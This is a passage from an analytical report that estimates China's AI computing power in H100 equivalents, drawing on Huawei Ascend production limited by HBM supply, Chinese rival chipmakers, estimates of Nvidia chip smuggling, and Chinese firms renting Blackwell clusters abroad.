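2. From late 2024 to the end of 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. Including failed packages, these used 7.6 million stacks.
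3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026.
4. Smuggled HBM went into some of the 910Cs made in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. The total is 430,000.

The remainder in the third step is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have 1.5 million left, enough for only 150,000 chips.

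The table shows the full estimate, with computing power calculated from each chip's peak speed.

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
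| **Total** | **1,500,000** | | **867,000** |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, probably because it uses a slightly higher speed for the 910C. It expects 23 million H100e from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, which is only about four times Huawei's number of chips.

Half of the chips in the estimate, 750,000, are 950PRs, and that number comes from a report of Huawei's planned shipments. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because both figures are based partly on Huawei's plans. The estimate also depends on the 950PR not needing true HBM. If it did, the 950PRs alone would take more than four times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from CXMT and XMC.

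Huawei should have enough logic dies. If a fifth of packages fail, 1.5 million finished chips need 3.75 million dies, at two per package. Even if SMIC could make only the 20,000 advanced wafers a month that Nikkei Asia's sources describe, Huawei's share could supply those dies at the 910C's reported yield of 40% and the corresponding yield of 58% for the 950's smaller dies.

Foreign HBM goes into 510,000 of the chips, and these provide 42% of the computing power. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, and Huawei will then have to replace the 430,000 910Cs with chips that use new memory. Customers are already competing for the 950DT. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

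Other forecasts for 2026 are lower. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects Chinese designers to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips, with Huawei making more than half, or at least 1.06 million. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States. Epoch AI's estimate would fall to about 2% of Nvidia's output if it left out the 950PR, so the estimates may differ partly because of which chips are counted as advanced.

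### Why estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 800,000

In June 2025, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) describes the figure as his response to lawmakers who feared China was gaining ground. Three months later, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 and called 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

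Later figures favour the higher estimate. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

Kessler's wording may explain much of the gap. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as referring to "production capacity". If officials counted only what Chinese factories could make with Chinese parts, they left out the TSMC dies and Samsung memory that Huawei relied on heavily in 2025. Officials may also have assumed that SMIC would devote little capacity to Ascend chips or get poor yields. Patel and colleagues objected that SMIC could make more than a million dies a year with less than 10% of its advanced capacity. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and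 almost half a million 910Bs, many of which Huawei could not finish for lack of memory.

Within six months the administration was using a much higher estimate. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that the decision to allow H200 sales relied partly on estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. That is close to the 4.3 million that the supply of logic dies alone would allow, but several times what the supply of HBM would allow. The higher estimate supported relaxing the controls, whereas the earlier one had supported the view that they were working. Both could have been checked against the supply of HBM.

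In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a similar range, but for 2026 and only for chips with Chinese memory. McGuire also cites sources familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. His deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000 turned out to be about right.

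| Year | Ascend chips | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues | Shipments, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Bloomberg Law | Kessler's estimate of capacity |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | Forecast of shipments |
| 2025 | 812,000 | The Decoder | IDC's count of shipments in China |
| 2026 | 1,500,000 | Epoch AI | Production, from memory supply |
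| 2026 | More than 1,060,000 | DIGITIMES | Forecast of high-end shipments |

ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since the start of 2024. Its total of 1.25 million is close to the 1.31 million that Patel and colleagues give for 2024 and 2025 together.

### The other Chinese designers

Huawei accounts for 51% of the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count but 77% of their computing power, because its domestic rivals' chips are much slower.

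| Designer | Chips shipped | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |
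| **Total** | **1,195,000** | **204,000** | **0.17** |

IDC's figures for 2025 suggest that the smaller firms have shipped more than this. IDC counts 1.65 million Chinese chips that year: 812,000 from Huawei, 265,000 from T-Head, and 116,000 each from Kunlunxin and Cambricon, which leaves about 341,000 from everyone else. ChinaTalk counts only 355,000 from the six smallest designers in the table over their whole history, partly because its figures for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around the middle of 2025. ChinaTalk also leaves out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but publish no specifications. Including the missing chips would change the total little, since another 100,000 at the average speed would add 17,000 H100e, less than 2% of all domestic computing power.

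Small discrepancies in the unit counts matter even less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives T-Head's shipments as 256,000, while The Decoder gives 265,000, presumably because someone swapped two digits. The difference equals about 1,400 H100e. IDC's definition of an AI chip matters more, since it may be broader than ChinaTalk's. IDC counts 160,000 AMD chips shipped in China in 2025, while ChinaTalk counts only 32,500 of the AMD chips designed for that market.

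Company filings are most useful for the specialist designers, several of which have sold shares to the public or plan to. A prospectus may state how many chips a company has shipped. Otherwise, an estimator can divide revenue by price, as Epoch AI does for Nvidia. Moore Threads, for example, expected revenue of about 1.52 billion yuan for 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs* (2026). That would be about 38,000 chips at an assumed price of 40,000 yuan each, or 15,000 at 100,000 yuan. Both figures are too high if some of the revenue came from gaming cards or complete servers. Because of the price rises of 2026, revenue can also now grow by 20% to 50% without any increase in the number of chips sold.

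Filings are much less useful for the largest suppliers. Huawei is not publicly listed. T-Head supplies Alibaba's own cloud business, and Alibaba's consolidated accounts exclude sales between its units. The best public confirmation of T-Head's 470,000 chips is in China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*, which cites people close to Alibaba as saying that T-Head had shipped "several hundred thousand".

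Sales targets should be checked against memory supply, just like Huawei's plans. Cambricon expects to sell more than 500,000 chips, according to *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* in Tom's Hardware. That is over four times the number IDC counted for 2025, and Tom's Hardware questions whether Cambricon can get the materials for its next model. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, which leaves a quarter for Cambricon and all the others. If DIGITIMES is right about total shipments, Huawei's rivals will ship at most about 1.06 million high-end chips this year. At the average speed of their past chips, that would be 180,000 H100e, about a fifth of Huawei's output, though newer models should be faster.

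## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Smugglers don't report their sales, so estimates rely on what prosecutors and reporters have found. Investigators outside China trace diversion, the step in which controlled chips leave the legal supply chain. Traders then resell the chips fairly openly inside China, because doing so doesn't break Chinese law. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so estimates of diversion and resale should be roughly equal.

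Epoch AI made both estimates in April 2026 and combined them to get an estimated total of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure covers finished chips and servers that physically entered China. It excludes smuggled HBM, which ends up in Huawei's output, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI starts its count in 2024 because an earlier CNAS study judged that the volume was fairly low at the end of 2023.

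The two calculations are:

- **Diversion:** smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share that reached China ÷ share detected
- **Resale:** smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

The main unknown in the diversion estimate is the amount of smuggling that investigators miss, and in the resale estimate it is the number of chips a typical seller handles.

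### The alleged cases

Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged diversion from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. They come to about 282,000 H100e:

| Case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Nine other cases | 27,000 | 26,500 | Court papers and press reports |
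| **Total, as rounded by Epoch AI** | **157,000** | **282,000** | |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the computing power, partly because many of their chips were allegedly B200s, a Blackwell model that counts as 2.5 H100e. A plea deal supports the belief that the chips in the Hao Global case reached China, but that case accounts for less than 1% of the computing power. The diversion estimate therefore depends mostly on how many chips from the two largest cases reached China.

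### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to sell restricted servers to buyers in China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its business in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that they sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. Supermicro was not a defendant, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. The company has said that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

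The pass-through company bought the full $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors gave a figure for only $510 million worth reaching China, shipped in April and May 2025. They also allege that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived, or 70,000 to 141,000 H100e. Counting only the $510 million would give about 29,000 H100e.

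The evidence has become stronger since Epoch AI published its estimate. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and the court has moved his trial from November to March 2027, according to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang remains at large.

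In August, Taiwan also charged nine people with forging documents to cover up exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes a report that the nine included two Supermicro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia. Some or all of those servers may already be included in the $2.5 billion, so adding the Taiwanese case to the table could count them twice.

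### Megaspeed and Nvidia's position

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's table lists the difference, 50,000 chips.

Chips may be missing from such a count because they are in storage or in transit, at a site that nobody inspected, or with another company outside China that bought them lawfully. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but ownership does not show where the chips are.

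Prosecutors tied Megaspeed to the Supermicro case on 8 December 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who allegedly conspired with Liaw and Chang to divert servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, and that Liaw allegedly then tried to have another company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. Shao is a fugitive, and Megaspeed has previously called its business lawful.

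The new charges affect the count because Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate, with different suppliers. If each of the 1,000 servers held eight B200s, they would add up to 20,000 H100e. The total would be about 7% too high if both rows of the table include these servers, and about 7% too low if the servers reached China but neither row includes them.

Nvidia once claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware, but its position has since shifted. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 over his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. In early December he told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). According to Inquisitr, he made the weaker claim that Nvidia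 had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and promised to find out. He conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

Nvidia is well placed to know where its chips are, since it sells them and inspects some of the sites. But it has a strong commercial interest in the answer, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, months before Huang's testimony. Inspections can also miss diversion. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used dummy servers to pass US inspections. Nobody has shown that something similar happened at Megaspeed, but if it did, fewer than 86,000 of its chips would be there.

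### How the detection rate changes the total

To estimate total smuggling from the alleged cases, Epoch AI first reduces their total to account for chips that may never have reached China. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that reporting is about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that has come to light, with a median estimate of about 25%.

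A simplified version uses the midpoint of each range:

1. Three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips reached China, which is 106,000 H100e.
2. Half of Megaspeed's missing chips did, which is 55,500.
3. The other ten cases add 28,000, for a total of about 190,000.
4. Multiplying by 80% for accuracy leaves 152,000.
5. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000.

The table repeats the last step for other detection rates, and for two different assumptions about the largest cases.

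| Share detected | Megaspeed diverted nothing | Midpoints for both cases | Every alleged chip reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,070,000 | 1,520,000 | 2,240,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 900,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 250,000 | 370,000 |
| 80% | 130,000 | 190,000 | 280,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, while the assumptions about Supermicro and Megaspeed only roughly double it. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for the diversion side, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its median is lower than the 610,000 above, so the simulation probably discounts the individual cases somewhat more. Dividing the full 282,000 by 25%, without the discounts, gives 1.1 million, about twice Epoch AI's median.

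Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The simulation probably uses the narrower one, because it fits the median of 24.5% given in the note. For the kind of skewed distribution that Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the model, the median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is 24.5% for 10% to 60% and 28% for 10% to 80%.

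The detection rate is based partly on rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but the comparison with other crimes is loose, because tax authorities can audit returns at random to find out how much evasion they normally miss, and nobody can do the same for smuggled chips.

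Using a single detection rate also assumes that large and small schemes are equally likely to be detected. A scheme worth billions of dollars is probably more likely to be detected than one worth a few million, because it involves more people and paperwork. If so, dividing the Supermicro case by 25% overestimates the total. At that rate, the undetected smuggling in the worked example would be about 455,000 H100e, equivalent to more than three additional schemes the size of the full $2.5 billion one. Smaller schemes could account for that amount, but there would have to be a great many of them.

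The detection rate should also rise over time, because prosecutors are still bringing charges over shipments from 2025, and each new case means that investigators had missed fewer chips than it seemed. If an estimator adds a case of 20,000 H100e but leaves the rate at 25%, the total rises by 64,000, even though those chips may well have already been counted in the undetected share.

### Counting the sellers inside China

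The resale estimate starts from the number of traders, for which Epoch AI draws on two newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. There is much less information about volumes. One seller told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order of 2,000.

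Epoch AI's ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. If both are skewed in the same way as the detection rate, their medians are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which multiply to 120,000 chips. But a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 chips per seller, so 75 sellers would handle about 200,000 chips if their volumes vary independently.

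Epoch AI's model falls between these two figures. It assumes that sellers tend to do well or badly together, but that each also varies on its own. The model then allows for buyers who arrange their own imports instead of using a grey-market seller. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers, and dividing by that share raises the 2024 range to roughly 145,000 to 245,000 chips.

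There was less reporting on the number of sellers for 2025, so Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200. Over both years, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers offered an average of about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. CNAS calculated that the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

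The stock of 100,000 chips looks too large. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, so the stock would be more than eight months' supply, and traders have little reason to hold that many expensive chips while newer models come out. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, or offered chips they did not yet have. The yearly flow may also have been larger than CNAS estimated.

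### The surge during the H20 ban

The best evidence on volume is the *Financial Times*'s count of more than $1 billion worth of chips smuggled during the H20 ban of April to July 2025. The B200 was the most sought after. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s, or roughly $42,000 a chip.

One trader, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of the total. At the same average price, that would be about 9,500 chips in three months, or 38,000 a year at that rate. Epoch AI raised its upper limit for sellers' volumes during the ban to 40,000 chips a year to allow for a trader of this size.

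The *Financial Times* figure should not be added to the Supermicro figure, because the two may include some of the same chips. The newspaper found that Supermicro's servers were popular on the grey market, and prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China through the scheme in April and May, the first half of the period the newspaper covered. The two figures could overlap almost completely or hardly at all. Epoch AI avoids double counting by using the newspaper's figure only on the resale side.

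The figure is also a minimum, since reporters can count only what they find. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e in 2025, an average of 120,000 a quarter. If they brought in at least that average during the ban period, the newspaper found no more than about 37% of what was smuggled in that period.

Some trade continued after the ban ended. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. This sample is far too small to measure the market.

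### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 is higher than the midpoint of its two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower one. This is because each run of the simulation draws one total from the diversion side and one from the resale side, then takes a weighted average. Both sides include a few very high totals, and an average that includes one of these is high too.

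For example, suppose each side is equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.2 million. Both medians are 500,000, but if we average each of the nine equally likely pairs of draws, the median of those averages is 700,000.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very high draw on one side is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw on the other. This is reasonable if each side gives independent information about the true total, but the two sides share several cases, and much of the evidence for both comes from the same few newspapers. Someone who thinks one method may be wrong could instead pick a side at random in each run and use its total. With Epoch AI's figures, this would give a median of about 600,000 and a 90% interval of very roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

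The agreement between the two sides is only weak confirmation, because their intervals are so wide that they would overlap heavily even if one median were three times the other.

### Why CNAS and ChinaTalk get lower totals

CNAS estimated smuggling for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025. The table compares their medians with Epoch AI's, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
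|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Over the two years combined, Epoch AI estimates about 28% more chips than the other two estimates but 54% more computing power. Much of the difference therefore comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in CNAS's estimate, and that the rest were mostly older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. With ChinaTalk's mix of chips, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips for 2025 would equal about 400,000 H100e.

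The evidence suggests that Blackwells made up a large share of the chips smuggled in 2025. The *Financial Times* found the B200 widely available, and prosecutors allege that Supermicro servers with B200s were going to China from April.

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e also contains a small conversion error. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 as an H100, but a third of them are A100s, which are about a third as fast. Correcting this would lower the 2024 figure to 103,000 H100e and the total to 415,000.

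The studies also model the trade differently. CNAS simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud providers as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send some to China. ChinaTalk applies the CNAS method to 2025, adjusting for the H20 ban and newly reported cases. Epoch AI, unlike CNAS and ChinaTalk, makes a separate estimate from the total of alleged cases and a detection rate. ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is the narrowest of the four, with a high end only about three times the low end. That seems overconfident, given that a single indictment had just raised its median by 30%.

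All three estimates count chips that arrived in China, whether or not they work well there. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips and that it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair one.

### What the customs records show

Customs records provide a check that doesn't require a detection rate or a count of sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because an exporter breaking US rules has a reason to hide the destination from the Malaysian authorities, but the importer doesn't need to hide the goods from Chinese customs.

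If the whole $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 102,000 chips at the Supermicro case's implied price of roughly $31,000 each, or 76,000 at the grey-market price of $42,000. With about half of them B200s, that is 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's combined median. The gap, which concerns only one country, is therefore large enough to support the view that smuggling runs well into six figures.

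The difference could also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells it to a company in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures at all, and the two customs services may classify the same machine differently. Some of the servers may have held legal chips, such as the H20, or no AI chips. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

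Researchers could test the Hong Kong explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore rose by a similar amount. If they did, much of the gap may reflect how the two countries record trade, although smugglers could have used those routes too.

Rising imports into Malaysia are weaker evidence. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware noted that this could point to smuggling, but Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and buyers were stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

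Records of individual shipments show much smaller amounts than the national totals. C4ADS looked for export records that named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, which is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap, and $268,000 on average, about the price of one server. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low because it includes only shipments whose paperwork names the chip.

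### Smuggling in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate ends with 2025, so a current total must also include an estimate for 2026, for which the evidence is much weaker. Epoch AI thinks the break-up of several large operations may have reduced smuggling. But China's shortage of chips has encouraged it, since most of the H200s that the US approved never reached the mainland.

If smugglers brought in as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, the total would rise from 660,000 H100e to about 1.1 million by the end of 2026. If they brought in half as much, it would reach about 900,000. Because newer chips are faster, smugglers could bring in considerably fewer of them and still reach roughly the same totals. About 190,000 B200s would match the computing power of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025.

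## Estimating the foreign chips China rents abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan, which US law generally allowed. Rented chips never enter China, so they don't appear in its customs records. One can estimate how many China rents either by adding up the deals that reporters have found, or by starting with all the chips available for rent and judging what share Chinese customers might have.

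### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A data centre could therefore let Chinese customers use chips that Nvidia could not sell them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that the data centre could even be in the United States.

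By contrast, chips that a Chinese company bought for its own sites abroad had needed a licence since 2023. Some companies may have acted as if this requirement had lapsed in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) describes a Reuters report on whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had obtained Blackwells without licences. In its guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) clarified that the requirement had not lapsed, but did not tell genuine data-centre operators to stop using the chips.

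Any chips that subsidiaries bought in this way are neither inside China nor rented, so a count could easily omit them. ChinaTalk's figure for remote access includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so it may cover some of these chips.

### Who rented, and for what

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably the largest renter. SemiAnalysis describes it as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. The two companies' largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, may grow to the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or 575,000 H100e. ChinaTalk calls their cluster in Johor, Malaysia, the biggest variable in its estimate.

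The other known deals are much smaller. Tan writes that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e). That is $80,000 per chip, nearly twice the grey-market price, but the rent also covers electricity, buildings and maintenance. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwells (roughly 5,750 H100e) in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. Alibaba has also rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through foreign cloud services.

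Least is known about neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking them for capacity, but could not find out how many neoclouds agreed.

### Did leading Chinese models train on Blackwells abroad?

There is fairly good evidence that leading Chinese companies trained models on rented Nvidia chips. Tan concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the new US rule would probably affect the training schedule for its next models, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Among start-ups, Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing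 power could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report.

The evidence for Blackwells in particular is weaker. Tan names the chips in only two cases, INF Tech and Tencent. INF Tech does not make a leading general-purpose model. Tencent's B200s are more relevant, but a contract for chips does not show whether Tencent used them for training or inference, or which model they trained.

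The size of each cluster at least shows what it could have trained. The table is based on the assumption that the chips run at 20% of their peak 16-bit speed, as in the earlier calculation for China Telecom's Ascends.

| Cluster | H100e | Time for a training run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | Nearly 3 years |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | 5 months |
| ByteDance and Oracle, if completed | 575,000 | 10 days |

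Tan says INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But together they are about as fast as the 8,192 Ascend chips on which China Telecom trained a 285-billion-parameter model. Even a fairly small rental can therefore produce a large model, though not one at the frontier.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance. Latency would hinder a training run spread over several countries. But when all the chips are in one data centre, they exchange data locally, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger barrier, which seems more likely. The recent delays at Z.AI and Moonshot would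 also be hard to explain if rented chips were useless for training.

### Why the estimates run from 670,000 to 9 million

ChinaTalk adds up projects to reach a median estimate of 1,026,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigns a range to each known cluster, a narrow one where the number of chips is confirmed, as at INF Tech, and a wide one for Johor. It adds ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents, then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

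King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound of 670,000 H100e counts the rentals in published reports. The upper bound starts from all the leading AI chips sold and removes those that Chinese customers could not have rented:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
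| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips | 16 million |
| Remove chips that cloud companies reserve for American frontier labs | 11 million |
| Break down the remaining buyers, whom sales data do not name | 9 million |

The upper bound of 9 million measures the size of the rental market more than China's use of it. China would reach that number only if its companies rented every available chip. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate. King's lower bound is about 7% of the 9 million, ChinaTalk's median is 11%, and the top of ChinaTalk's range is 20%.

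The two lower figures differ mainly in how much renting they assume went unnoticed. ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's 670,000 H100e. If King's figure is taken as the known rentals, that ratio implies that reporters found two-thirds of all rented capacity. Epoch AI assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. At that rate, 670,000 H100e of known rentals would imply a total of 2.7 million, or 30% of the rental market. A higher detection rate is reasonable for renting, because it was legal and companies had less reason to hide it. But prosecutors had no reason to investigate it, and much of the evidence on smuggling comes from indictments.

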